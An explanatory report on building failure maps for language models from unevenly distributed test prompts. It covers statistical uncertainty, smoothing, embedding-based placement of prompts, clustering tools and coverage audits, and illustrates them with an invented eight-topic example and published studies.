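# Mapping where AI model failures cluster when test prompts cover the task space unevenly

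## What a failure map shows and what data it starts from

A failure map is an estimate of how often an AI model fails at each kind of task people may give it. Most of these models are language models, which take in text and produce text in reply. A tester makes the map from a limited set of test questions that the model has already answered. These sets are usually uneven, with perhaps hundreds of questions about programming but only a handful in a language that few testers speak. This causes much of the difficulty, because a model can look excellent or terrible by luck alone where questions are scarce.

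### Prompts, failures and rates

A prompt is the whole text that a model receives, such as a question, an instruction, or a contract with a request to summarise it. A failure is a response that is wrong or unacceptable under a stated scoring rule. Testers record a failure as 1 and any other response as 0. For an arithmetic problem, the rule can be a simple comparison with an answer key. For open-ended tasks, a person or another model judges the response.

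What counts as a failure therefore depends partly on the rule. In *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (2026), 49 of 450 answers that Qwen models gave on the mathematics benchmark MATH hit the length limit before reaching a final answer. An accuracy score counts these answers as zero, the same as wrong solutions, but the fix may be different. DeepSeek's models hit the limit five times on the same benchmark, and a larger limit removed all five cases. Judges also introduce errors. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) found that an automated judge and a human reader agreed on 80% of 200 responses to a safety benchmark.

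Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can succeed on one run and fail on the next. Broadwater and Broadwater accordingly give each prompt i an unknown probability of failure, pᵢ, and treat every response as a 0-or-1 draw with that probability. The failure rate is the probability of failure for prompts drawn from a stated part of the tasks under a stated weighting:

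p = Σ wᵢpᵢ, where the weights wᵢ add up to 1.

Someone has to choose the weights, and the choice changes the result. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) contains 255,854 questions about Taiwan, spread very unevenly across subjects. One Qwen model answers 82.2% of them correctly. Capping each subject's weight at 150 questions lowers that score to 80.1%, because the model averages 85.5% on subjects with at least 2,000 questions and 77.4% on those with fewer than 500.

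The task space is the set of possible prompts together with some notion of which prompts are close to each other. Testers usually measure closeness with an embedding, a list of numbers that a separate model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The example picture for *faultmap*, an open-source tool for finding failures of language models, shows each prompt's embedding reduced from 1,536 numbers to three. A region is any part of the task space for which the tester estimates a rate. It can be a topic label, a cluster found by an algorithm, or the neighbourhood of a single prompt.

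### What an average hides

Most published test results are a single number per benchmark, so a user learns little about how well a model does the specific kind of task they need. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) breaks down one such number by type of task. On the MATH benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini was right 75.1% of the time on counting combinations and arrangements, but 49.1% of the time on working out geometric relationships with trigonometry.

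The average failure rate can also stay nearly the same while more sampling reveals many more prompts on which the model can fail. Broadwater and Broadwater tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 5,694 safety prompts. With five answers per prompt, 7.50% of the responses were unsafe, and 771 prompts had produced at least one unsafe response. With 150 answers per prompt, 7.54% of the responses were unsafe, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe response had risen to 1,554. Five answers per prompt were enough to estimate the average but missed about half of the prompts that 150 answers showed could produce an unsafe response.

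Whether a model answers a question correctly can also depend on how the question is worded. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) measures, for each question, the share of rewordings with the same meaning that a model answers correctly. It points out that a model that is dependable on a narrow set of questions can have the same average as one that is erratic on a broad set. *K-Bench* (2026), a test on real requests from scientific work, concludes that researchers should study the failing cases rather than the pooled mean.

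### Eight topics and a thousand prompts

The running example uses an invented model and invented test results. The model answered 1,000 prompts in eight topics, once each, and failed 100 of them. We assume that the prompts were drawn independently from their topics and that the judge made no mistakes.

| Topic | Failures / prompts | Raw failure rate | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
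| Coding | 32/400 | 8.0% | 1.4 |
| Mathematics | 25/250 | 10.0% | 1.9 |
| Summarising | 9/150 | 6.0% | 1.9 |
| Medical advice | 18/100 | 18.0% | 3.8 |
| Tax law | 10/50 | 20.0% | 5.7 |
| Foreign-language contracts | 1/25 | 4.0% | 3.9 |
| Laboratory safety | 5/15 | 33.3% | 12.2 |
| Swahili dialogue | 0/10 | 0.0% | 0.0 |
| All topics | 100/1,000 | 10.0% | 0.9 |

The last column measures how far a raw rate would typically stray from the true one if the tester drew a fresh set of prompts of the same size. A single 0-or-1 outcome with failure probability p has variance p(1 − p). The average of n independent outcomes has that variance divided by n, and the square root gives the standard error:

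SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

Because p is unknown, testers use the observed rate instead. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a language model test as a sample from a much larger unseen population, so the score is an estimate and should be reported with its standard error and the number of questions. An interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the score should contain the true value in about 95 of 100 such tests.

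If the true failure rate is 10%, 400 prompts give a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9/400), or 1.5 percentage points, and an observed rate of 10% has an interval from 7.1% to 12.9%. With 10 prompts, the standard error is 9.5 points and the interval runs from −8.6% to 28.6%. Using 40 times as many prompts makes the estimate only about six times as precise, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts. The 10-prompt interval also includes negative failure rates, which are impossible. This is a sign that the formula works poorly with so few prompts, since, as Miller notes, it rests on a theorem about large numbers of questions.

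The standard error formula doesn't work for Swahili dialogue, where all ten prompts succeeded. The observed failure rate is 0, so the formula gives a standard error of 0, which would mean that ten prompts had established the rate with certainty. But ten prompts can all succeed even if the true failure rate is well above zero. The chance of that is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, if the true rate is 10%, and 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, if it is 20%.

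The raw table doesn't settle which topic is weakest. Laboratory safety has the highest failure rate, 33%, but that is only 5 failures in 15 questions. Its rate is 13 points above tax law's, and the standard error of that difference (the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors) is also about 13 points. Coding has the most failures only because the tester asked 400 coding questions. The best-supported weakness is probably medical advice, whose rate is 10 points above coding's with a standard error of 4 points on the difference. This is good evidence that medical advice is a weak topic, but not that it is the weakest. Swahili dialogue is at the bottom of the table with a rate of 0%, yet its true rate could be above that of medical advice. One different outcome would have raised its observed rate to 10%, level with mathematics, while one different outcome in coding shifts the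 rate by a quarter of a point.

### The same trouble in disease maps

Epidemiologists who map disease rates also work with uneven data, since one county may have millions of people and another a few hundred, much as a test set may have many prompts for one task and few for another. Elliott and Wartenberg (2004), in *Spatial Epidemiology*, trace maps of disease rates back to the 1800s, when they were used to track yellow fever and cholera, and cite a survey that counted 49 disease atlases by 1991. Such maps have been useful. American cancer atlases of the 1970s showed a regional excess of mouth and throat cancer among women, and follow-up studies identified the risk from smokeless tobacco.

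*The Most Dangerous Equation* (Wainer, 2007) gives the standard illustration. The American counties with the lowest rates of kidney cancer and those with the highest are both mostly rural, lie in the Midwest, South and West, and are often next to each other, so clean air and fresh food are a poor explanation for the low rates. The counties in both groups have small populations. A county of 100 people with no kidney-cancer deaths falls in the lowest group, and a single death puts it among the highest. The square-root rule that explains this dates back to Abraham de Moivre in 1730.

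Errors of this kind systematically bias decisions based on the map. Riggan, Manton and colleagues (1991) pointed out that officials who rank environmental clean-ups by raw local rates systematically favour the smallest populations, because chance produces the most extreme rates there. A developer who always retrains a model on the topic with the highest measured failure rate would similarly risk favouring topics with few test prompts.

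Statisticians commonly correct for uneven sample sizes with shrinkage, which pulls each estimate towards a common value, more strongly where data are few. But shrinkage creates a misleading pattern of its own. Gelman and Price (1999), in *All Maps of Parameter Estimates Are Misleading*, took the sample sizes from a survey of radon gas in homes, where counties had between 1 and 261 measurements, and worked out what a map would look like if the true county levels varied purely at random. On a map of raw averages, counties with fewer than about six measurements are much more likely than the others to appear among the highest tenth. On a map corrected with shrinkage, the same counties are disproportionately unlikely to appear among the highest, and a thinly sampled area looks uniform however much its true levels vary. Both maps show patterns caused by the sample sizes, which readers mistake for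 patterns in the radon.

For this reason a failure map needs three layers: the estimated rate, the coverage and the confidence. Coverage is how many independent test prompts lie in or near each part of the task space. It depends only on the prompts, so a tester can calculate it before running the model. Confidence is how precisely the data determine the rate. It depends on the coverage, the rate itself, the judge and whatever the method assumes about neighbouring regions. The map needs both because a rate can appear precise even where coverage is low. The textbook formula gives Swahili dialogue a standard error of zero, and a reader can spot the mistake only from the count of ten prompts. A method that fills gaps from neighbouring regions can also give a narrow interval for a region with no prompts at all.

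### From image classifiers to language models

Machine-learning developers had long compared error rates across labelled groups, such as those defined by age or sex. Around 2021 and 2022, several teams began to search for unlabelled groups on which models performed poorly. A neural network represents similar inputs by similar lists of numbers, so in *The Spotlight*, d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021) looked for clusters of inputs with similar lists and high errors. In a set of Amazon reviews, their method found the ones in Spanish, which an English-trained model consistently classified as negative.

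*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) calls such a group a slice, meaning a set of examples that share an attribute. In its motivating example, models trained to find collapsed lungs in X-rays can learn to detect the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert as treatment, and then often fail on patients who have not yet received one. A missed diagnosis is most dangerous for these patients, and good overall accuracy can hide the fault. The team also built 1,235 test cases with a known weak slice. Their method found the slice in 36% of the cases and earlier methods in no more than 23%, so a map that shows no weak slices may have missed some.

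Tools for language models followed, mostly from 2025 on. Zeng and colleagues' method sorts a benchmark's questions into a tree of increasingly narrow skills and identifies the branches where accuracy is significantly below a chosen threshold. *ProbeLLM* (2026) generates new questions from existing benchmarks and clusters the failures. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) groups tasks mainly by which models fail on them and only slightly by their text. Saban started with 2,664 tasks and 18 models, kept the tasks that at least one leading model failed, and obtained 25 clusters. *faultmap* embeds the prompts, clusters them and tests each cluster for an elevated failure rate. Its separate audit looks for users' prompts with no test prompt nearby. By default, *faultmap* discards clusters of fewer than ten prompts before testing, so it would test a cluster of the ten Swahili prompts but not a cluster of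 nine.

### Smoothing against resolution

Smoothing means estimating the failure rate at one place partly from outcomes at neighbouring places. Resolution is the size of the smallest weakness the map can distinguish from its surroundings. Smoothing over a wider neighbourhood includes more prompts and so gives a steadier estimate, but it blends any weakness narrower than the neighbourhood into its surroundings. If a tester pools tax law with foreign-language contracts, the 11 failures in 75 prompts give a rate of 14.7% with a standard error of 4.1 points, compared with 5.7 points for tax law alone. But if the model is weak on tax and sound on contracts, the pooled rate will tend to be too low for tax and too high for contracts.

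A map of adult leukaemia in the West Midlands of England, reproduced by Elliott and Wartenberg, shows how much variation can disappear when rates are shrunk towards the overall mean. The raw rates, for wards of about 5,000 people, differ more than threefold, and many of the extremes are in the thinly populated countryside. After shrinkage, the map is much flatter and every extreme has gone. Most of them were presumably noise, but Elliott and Wartenberg warn that a real excess in a sparsely populated area could disappear in the same way, a danger that also applies to smoothing between neighbours.

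d'Eon and colleagues faced the same choice when searching for weak spots in neural networks. They tried windows covering between 0.1% and 10% of the data. Towards the small end, they could see nothing that the examples had in common, and the largest windows included too much. They settled on 2% for image models and 5% for the rest. In the invented test set, 5% is 50 prompts, which is the combined total for laboratory safety, foreign-language contracts and Swahili dialogue. A window covering all three would show 6 failures in 50, or 12%, and the 33% failure rate for laboratory safety would not appear on the map.

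## Choosing how to place prompts so that neighbours fail alike

A tester has to decide which prompts are neighbours before choosing how wide a neighbourhood to average over. In the invented test set, prompts are neighbours if they share one of the eight topic labels, so a coding prompt is a neighbour of every other coding prompt but of no tax prompt. A different rule would group the same thousand prompts differently and produce a different map from the same answers.

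### What every failure map assumes

A test set contains a tiny part of what users may ask. To conclude anything about a prompt outside the set, the tester has to assume that the prompts close to it fail at a similar rate. If p(x) is the probability that the model fails on prompt x, and d(x, x′) is the distance between two prompts, one way to write this is

|p(x) − p(x′)| ≤ L × d(x, x′),

where the constant L limits how quickly the failure rate can change from place to place.

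A tester can estimate p(x) as the share of failures among the k prompts nearest to x. The random error in this estimate shrinks as k grows. But the neighbours' true failure rates may also differ from p(x), and running the model on the same neighbours more times doesn't reduce the error this causes.

For example, suppose that 20 of the 100 medical prompts ask for a dose calculation, and that 12 of the 18 medical failures are among them. The failure rate is then 60% for dose calculations and 7.5% for the other 80 prompts. The topic's rate of 18% is correct as an average over medical prompts, but it would mislead a nurse who wants to know how often the model gets doses wrong. The assumption that neighbours fail alike matters when someone applies an average to a particular prompt, or uses one region's results to fill in another's.

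Testers mostly use four kinds of placement:

| Placement | Two prompts are close if | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic labels | they have the same label | a label for every prompt | differences within a topic and similarities between topics |
| Text embedding | their texts have similar meanings | the text and an embedding model | differences in difficulty between similar texts |
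| Hand-defined axes | they make similar demands, such as the same amount of reasoning | a scoring guide for each axis and a rater | causes of failure for which nobody wrote an axis |
| Other models' failures | the same models fail on both | many models' results on every prompt | failures peculiar to the tested model |

Topic labels are the easiest to read on a map, but they show only whether two prompts share a topic, not how close different topics are. By label, foreign-language contracts are as far from tax law as from coding, although a model that misreads legal text might fail on both contracts and tax law. An embedding gives a graded distance between any two texts, including new requests that nobody has labelled. Smoothing methods such as Gaussian processes can use these distances directly, but only testing can show whether the distances are related to failure.

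### Predicting hidden failures from neighbours

The best direct evidence comes from Broadwater and Broadwater (September 2026). They tested two small language models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B, on the same 5,694 prompts from the safety benchmark AIR-Bench. Each model answered every prompt five times and then, in a separate experiment, another 150 times.

The test covers the 4,923 Qwen prompts and 5,610 Gemma prompts that produced no failure in the five runs. In the 150 runs, 790 of these Qwen prompts (16.0%) and 214 of these Gemma prompts (3.8%) failed at least once. Broadwater and Broadwater call these hidden failures. Every prompt tested had the same record of five clean answers, so a method has to use the prompt's content and the results for other prompts to predict which ones will fail later.

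Broadwater and Broadwater's simplest method uses an embedding of 1,024 numbers. For each prompt, it finds the 20 nearest prompts and calculates the share of them that failed at least once in the five runs. AIR-Bench has about 18 prompts for each of its 314 intents, so many of a prompt's 20 nearest neighbours would probably be variants of the same request, which could make the method look better than it is. Broadwater and Broadwater therefore divided the prompts into five parts (folds), kept all prompts with the same intent in one fold, and took a prompt's neighbours only from the other four.

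They ranked the prompts by this share and examined the top tenth. For Qwen, that meant 493 prompts, of which about 79 would be hidden failures by chance. The ranking found 183, or 2.31 times as many. For Gemma, it found 39 in 561, which is 1.82 times the chance figure of 21. They also trained more elaborate rankings on the results of the five runs, mostly with XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees:

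| Ranking | Qwen: hidden failures in top 493 | Gemma: hidden failures in top 561 |
|---|---|---|
| Failure share of 20 nearest neighbours | 183 (2.31×) | 39 (1.82×) |
| XGBoost, embedding and text features | 201 (2.54×) | 40 (1.87×) |
| XGBoost, all features | 198 (2.50×) | 44 (2.06×) |
| XGBoost, embedding only | 193 (2.44×) | 37 (1.73×) |
| XGBoost, text features only | 196 (2.48×) | 24 (1.12×) |
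| XGBoost, benchmark's own labels only | 99 (1.25×) | 32 (1.50×) |
| Logistic regression, embedding and text features | 129 (1.63×) | 33 (1.54×) |
| Longest prompt first | 65 (0.82×) | 35 (1.64×) |

The text features are 35 simple measures such as length, punctuation and readability. For Qwen, they predict hidden failures about as well as the embedding does, but for Gemma they are nearly useless. Prompt length predicts them for Gemma but is worse than chance for Qwen. So a placement that suits one model may not suit another, even on the same prompts. The benchmark's own labels do poorly for both models, but the comparison is a bit unfair because each intent stays within one fold, so the training data never contain the intent label of the prompt being ranked.

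The learned rankings are only slightly better than counting failures among neighbours, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a simple map. But the top tenth of the neighbour ranking contains only 23% of Qwen's hidden failures and 18% of Gemma's, so a prompt can still fail even if few of its neighbours do.

The outcomes are also uncertain. The automated judge agreed with a human reader 80% of the time, a Cohen's kappa of 0.598 (kappa corrects for chance agreement, and 1 is perfect). The human, one of the two authors, accepted 19% of the responses that the judge had marked as failures. A single false alarm in 150 answers is enough to make a prompt count as a hidden failure, so some of what the neighbours predict may be the judge's mistakes.

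Broadwater and Broadwater note that their scores rank prompts but don't estimate each prompt's failure probability. They showed that prediction carries over to new intents within one benchmark, but didn't test new subject areas, real users' traffic or a changed system. Their 95% intervals, 2.30 to 2.81 for Qwen's 2.54 and 1.34 to 2.36 for Gemma's 1.87, don't account for the variation from retraining the ranking or the similarity of prompts with the same intent. They also regard the comparisons between feature sets as exploratory, because they can't show that they chose which set to report before seeing the deep results. A smaller trial on the 313 prompts of StrongREJECT, another safety benchmark, adds little evidence. With no safety instruction, a learned ranking found 3 of 21 hidden failures among 28 selected prompts, 1.41 times the chance rate.

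### Same topic, different difficulty

A more basic weakness of embeddings is that they can place prompts of different difficulty close together. *PROMPT2BOX* (Bhuiya, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for a romantic story and a request for a 500-word story about a romantic adventure between a robot and a person. The two are close in meaning, but the second is harder because fewer answers satisfy it. If a model does well on the first and badly on the second, a method that averages the two may flag romantic stories as a weakness, when the model is actually struggling with the added requirements.

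Their remedy gives each prompt a box in the embedding space instead of a point. The centre of the box represents the subject and its size represents how general the prompt is, so the box for the detailed request should lie inside the box for the simple one. For prompts a and b, they measure this as

p(b | a) = volume of the overlap of a and b / volume of a,

which is 1 when a lies entirely inside b. They trained the system on about 203,000 examples, including chains of prompts that GPT-4.1 had rewritten into more and more general forms.

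Bhuiya and colleagues then predicted the quality score of a model's answer from the scores on the five nearest prompts, using 17 models. The typical error (root mean squared error) was 1.528 with boxes and 1.606 with an ordinary embedding trained on the same data. When they left out the training pairs in which one prompt is a more specific version of the other, both methods had an error of 1.561. The shape of the representation therefore made no difference by itself. Training on those pairs helped the boxes, which could use the information about which prompt was more specific, but it made the ordinary embedding worse because it could only treat the two prompts as similar.

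The advantage was smaller when Bhuiya and colleagues used the boxes to find weak spots. They sorted prompts into a tree of clusters and counted those with average scores in roughly the lowest quarter. With boxes, they found 7.7% more such clusters than with ordinary embeddings, or 13.5% more by a measure that gives large clusters more weight. They used a different clustering method for each representation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the boxes. A higher count also doesn't prove that the extra clusters are real weaknesses, and the researchers didn't have experts check them.

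The evidence that the boxes capture specificity is better. In the box tree, the more specific of two similar prompts lay deeper 68% of the time, compared with 53% in the ordinary tree and 50% by chance. Box size also tracked answer quality more closely than prompt length did, with 45% less error on one data set and 18% less on another. Bhuiya and colleagues warn that the method may work less well in specialised subjects and in languages with little training data, where test prompts are often scarce too.

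A tester can also measure difficulty on axes that people have defined. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 scoring guides, each rating a question's demands from 0 to 5 or more on one axis, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of social science. One axis, volume, distinguishes an exercise with ten easy sums from an exercise with one. A language model applied the guides to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. A separate score recorded how hard each answer is to guess.

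Zhou and colleagues tested whether these 19 ratings could predict which questions 15 language models would get right. They measured this by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On questions similar to those in the training data, the ratings scored 0.84 and a text embedding scored 0.81. The scores were 0.81 and 0.74 when whole tasks were held out, and 0.75 and 0.48 when whole benchmarks were held out.

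This result is a reason for caution about using text similarity to extend a map to unfamiliar tasks. But it is a weak test of today's embeddings, because Zhou and colleagues used GloVe, an older method that gives each word a fixed list of numbers, and averaged those lists over the question. A language model they trained on the question text did better on the held-out benchmarks, at 0.69, but still worse than the ratings. The ratings also have gaps. Only about 300 questions required much understanding of other people's minds, very few reached the highest levels of difficulty, and there is no axis for navigation.

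### Placing prompts by which models fail

The same models can fail on prompts that look nothing alike. Saban reports that 162 of 363 multi-turn conversations, mostly the longest ones, formed a single cluster because all five tested models failed on them. The conversations tested many skills, so a text embedding would probably have placed them far apart.

For single questions, Saban's *FailureScope* (June 2026) describes each task by 18 numbers, one per model, recording whether that model passed or failed. It multiplies these by 1 − α, multiplies a text embedding by α, and joins the two lists. Saban chose α = 0.1. Squared distance squares the weights, so the text has a weight of 0.01 and the pass/fail results have a weight of 0.81.

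Saban compared the resulting clusters on the 1,253 tasks that at least one leading model had failed. Clustering by text alone gave 15 clusters and left 45.2% of the tasks unclustered. Only 40.0% of these clusters mixed tasks from different benchmarks. Clustering by failures alone gave 16 clusters and left 20.3% of the tasks unclustered, and 81.2% of these clusters mixed benchmarks. Saban concludes that knowing which models fail on a task is more useful for organising failures than knowing the task's text.

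The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it looks. Saban's main measure of cluster quality is the silhouette, which compares a task's average distance a to its own cluster with its average distance b to the nearest other cluster:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b).

The score runs from −1 to 1, and higher values mean more compact and better separated clusters. It was 0.21 for failures alone and 0.09 for text alone, but each figure measures distances in a different space. Many tasks can have identical lists of passes and failures, so compact clusters form easily when tasks are placed by failures alone. A better test would compare how well each placement predicts the failures of a model that wasn't used to make it.

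The silhouettes don't support the choice of α either. Saban says he selected 0.1 as optimal by this measure, but its silhouette is 0.119, lower than at 0 (0.21), 0.3 (0.28) and 0.5 (0.15). Setting α to 0.1 does have the advantage of giving the most clusters (25) and leaving out only 3.0% of the tasks. Keeping borderline tasks in the calculation may partly explain the low silhouette.

Missing data are a bigger concern. Twelve of the 18 models had no results for three of the six benchmarks, and 55.2% of the entries in the pass-and-fail table were missing. Saban filled each gap with the model's average over the tasks it had attempted. Tasks from those three benchmarks therefore share the same twelve filled-in values, which makes them neighbours whatever the models would have done. The map also depends heavily on the method of filling gaps. With zeros instead of averages, the silhouette score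 rises from 0.119 to 0.774 and the number of clusters drops from 25 to 10.

To show that the clusters weren't an accident, Saban shuffled each model's results among the tasks 1,000 times, which keeps the model's pass rate but breaks any link with other models' failures. The real data had a silhouette of 0.140 in that run, while the shuffled data averaged −0.085 and never reached 0.140. But Saban reused the original clusters for the shuffled data instead of finding new ones, and clusters fitted to one dataset usually fit a shuffled version badly. The shuffling also scatters the filled-in values, so the gaps alone could produce a positive result.

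A more practical test is whether the clusters save work in evaluating a new model. Saban held out each model in turn, built clusters from the other 17, and tried to rank the clusters by how weak the held-out model was on each, using a limited number of tasks. The table shows the agreement with the true ranking as Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| How the tasks were chosen | 10 tasks | 25 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
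|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Spread over benchmarks | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Spread over difficulty levels | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Most informative by item response theory | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Most uncertain outcomes | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Spread over failure clusters | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

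(Item response theory is a statistical model from educational testing that estimates how difficult and how informative each question is.)

Choosing tasks by cluster clearly helps at 10 and 50 tasks, but at 25 it does about the same as random choice, within the error. At 100, spreading the tasks over the benchmarks does about as well (0.76 against 0.74). By 500, three other methods do better, and choosing the most uncertain tasks recovers the ranking perfectly. The comparison also favours the clusters, because the ranking to be recovered is of those same clusters.

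Other models' failures help predict a new model's failures. Saban predicted whether a held-out model would fail more than half the tasks in a cluster from the most similar other model. This gave an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.74 for a majority vote of the models. The 18 models varied widely in ability, but each held-out model came from the same range as the others. Saban doesn't claim that the clusters would suit a much stronger model without being rebuilt.

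A placement like this can't locate a user's new prompt until many models have answered it, and its clusters can be hard to describe. A second language model checked an earlier version with 15 clusters and judged that only 54.7% of the sampled tasks fitted their cluster's name. Tasks with the same scoring fault will also end up together. All four leading models failed 453 of the 500 basic Python exercises from one benchmark, MBPP, but only 4 of 164 from another, HumanEval. This gap looks more like a scoring problem than a weakness in the models.

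Combining text with failures can let one correct the other. *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses embeddings of questions and their solutions to first guess which skills each question needs, then revises the guess using models' actual answers. The text gives a starting point where answers are scarce.

### What a two-dimensional picture loses

Testers often reduce embeddings from hundreds of dimensions to two so that they can show them as a scatter plot. Some distortion is unavoidable. In 1,024 dimensions, 1,025 points can all be equally far from one another, but on a flat page at most three can. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, cite a proof that any method for drawing data in a fixed number of dimensions misrepresents neighbours for almost all data sets.

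They study t-SNE, one of the most popular methods. It turns the distances from each point i into probabilities that the other points are its neighbours:

P(j | i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ²/2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ²/2σᵢ²),

where the sum runs over all points other than i, and σᵢ sets how far the neighbourhood reaches. It then moves points around the page until probabilities calculated from their positions there match the original ones as closely as possible.

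Adding the same constant C to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by exp(−C/2σᵢ²), which cancels, so the plot stays the same. Suppose two pairs of prompts have squared distances of 1 and 4, so the second pair is twice as far apart as the first. Adding 100 makes them 101 and 104, and the second pair is then only 1.5% further apart, but the plot doesn't show the difference. Bergam and colleagues use this property to prove that a plot with perfectly separated clusters could have come from data with almost no separation.

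The plots can also break up real clusters. Bergam and colleagues show that tiny changes in the distances can produce completely different plots, and in one experiment adding a single point destroyed two clear clusters. *TopoMap* (2020) gives an example in which t-SNE splits one tightly connected group and scatters the pieces. Bergam and colleagues also cite work reporting that UMAP, a similar method, has misrepresented neighbourhoods in genetic data.

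Outliers are a particular problem on a failure map drawn with t-SNE. Bergam and colleagues prove that t-SNE can't draw one point very far from all the others, and they found that outliers in the data often end up inside a cluster. A prompt unlike any other in the test set could then appear to have many neighbours.

For these reasons, testers should calculate neighbours and failure rates from the original distances and use the plot only to display the results. Broadwater and Broadwater did this, finding neighbours in all 1,024 dimensions and using a two-dimensional version for illustration. It is also common to apply a milder reduction before the analysis, as Saban did by reducing the data to 30 dimensions with UMAP before clustering. This changes how small a weakness the map can resolve, but testers should check that neighbouring prompts are still neighbours after the reduction.

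### Checking the assumption on held-out prompts

Anyone with an embedding and a table of test results can check whether neighbours fail alike:

1. Put prompts that are variants of one another, such as those with the same intent, template or source document, into one group.
2. Hold out some of the groups. For each prompt in them, predict the probability of failure as the share of failures among its k nearest prompts in the remaining groups.
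3. Make a second prediction for the same prompt, using the overall failure rate in the remaining groups.
4. Repeat until every group has had its turn, and compare the average squared errors of the two predictions.

If a prompt's neighbours don't predict its failure better than the overall failure rate does, the tester has no evidence that this placement helps for this model. Holding out single prompts would make the check too easy to pass, because a near-copy of each prompt would often remain among its neighbours.

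In the invented test set the prompts are independent, so it is fair to hold out one prompt at a time and treat the rest of its topic as its neighbours. Predicting the held-out outcomes from the overall failure rate gives an average squared error of 0.0902, and using the topic rates reduces it by 1.2%, to 0.0891. Single outcomes are mostly unpredictable, so there is little room for improvement. Even if the raw rates in the table were exactly right, predicting from them would give an expected error of 0.0875, about 3% below the overall rate's. If the topics made no difference, the topic rates would on average do 0.7% worse than the overall rate, because the rates for small topics would reflect chance. A tester can find this last figure for real data by shuffling the outcomes among the prompts and repeating the check many times.

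Predictions from neighbours should be compared with the overall average rather than with randomly chosen neighbours, which are easier to beat. Bhuiya and colleagues report that boxes reduce the prediction error by 16.5% relative to a random baseline with an error of 1.829. If that baseline averages the scores of five random prompts, the noise in those scores adds to its error, and the overall average would have an error of about 1.829/√1.2, or 1.67. Boxes would then reduce the error by 8.5% relative to the overall average, and the better ordinary embedding would reduce it by 6.6%.

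When failures are rare, squared error barely changes, so a more informative measure is how many failures fall in the top tenth of a ranking, which Broadwater and Broadwater used. Both measures mostly reflect the parts of the task space with the most prompts. In the invented test set, coding, mathematics and summarising make up 80% of the prompts, and Swahili dialogue makes up 1%. A placement could therefore pass the check easily and still be useless for Swahili, and the ten Swahili prompts are too few to find out.

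## Measuring coverage before reading any failure rate

A tester should look for areas with few prompts, such as Swahili dialogue, before running the model. Someone who has already seen a 33% failure rate for laboratory safety may find it hard to disregard, even though it comes from only 15 prompts.

### Counts and distances

The simplest measure of coverage is the number of test prompts in each region, but a count can hide gaps inside a topic. If all 100 medical prompts were about adults, the map would have no evidence about children, and the count would not show this.

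A tester can find gaps in coverage by computing the embedding of any possible prompt and measuring the distance to its k-th nearest test prompt. With k = 1, a single stray test prompt makes an area look covered. Estimating a failure rate takes more than one prompt, so k = 10 is a better choice, because the distance is then small only where at least ten test prompts lie nearby.

To find out whether the gaps matter, the tester also needs a sample of what users really ask. The coverage audit in *faultmap* compares the two sets of prompts:

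1. It embeds the test prompts and the users' prompts.
2. It finds the nearest test prompt to each user prompt, and treats the user prompt as uncovered if that distance is above a threshold.
3. It clusters the uncovered prompts and reports each cluster of at least five as a gap.
4. A language model gives each gap a name.

The coverage score is the share of user prompts that have a test prompt nearby. In the documentation's example, the score is 82% and there are three gaps, one of which contains 28 prompts about setting up two-factor authentication. The audit separately lists uncovered prompts that fit no gap. Testers should read that list too, since many rare requests can add up to a large share of use.

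A high coverage score does not guarantee a reliable failure rate, because one nearby test prompt is enough to cover a user prompt but too few to estimate how often the model fails. Raising the threshold also raises the score without adding any tests, so a tester who compares two test sets should set the same threshold for both instead of letting *faultmap* choose it. Embeddings also often miss differences in difficulty, so an easy question about a medicine can count as covering a hard one.

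### How far benchmarks are from real use

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compared 43 benchmarks for AI agents (models that act through software such as a web browser) with a US government catalogue of occupations. It defines coverage as the share of the catalogue's categories that the tasks reach. Together the benchmarks reached 56.5% of work domains and 85.4% of skills. The number of tasks was a poor guide to coverage. WebShop's 12,251 tasks reached 8.7% of the domains, while GDPval's 220 reached 47.8%.

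A single task is enough to count a category as covered, so even 56.5% overstates the benchmarks' coverage. Legal work made up 0.3% (about 58) of the 19,179 examples that Wang and colleagues counted, and management made up 1.4%. Most of the work in both fields is digital, so agents could plausibly do some of it. The benchmarks concentrate on computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment.

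Safety benchmarks are narrow in a different way. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two sets of harmful requests, with 9,089 real user queries. Prompts within the benchmarks had a similarity to one another of 0.18 or 0.19, depending on the method, but their similarity to the user queries was about 0.06. The user queries may be just as dissimilar to one another because they cover so many topics, so this comparison mainly shows that the benchmarks are narrow. By two other measures, the benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the user queries.

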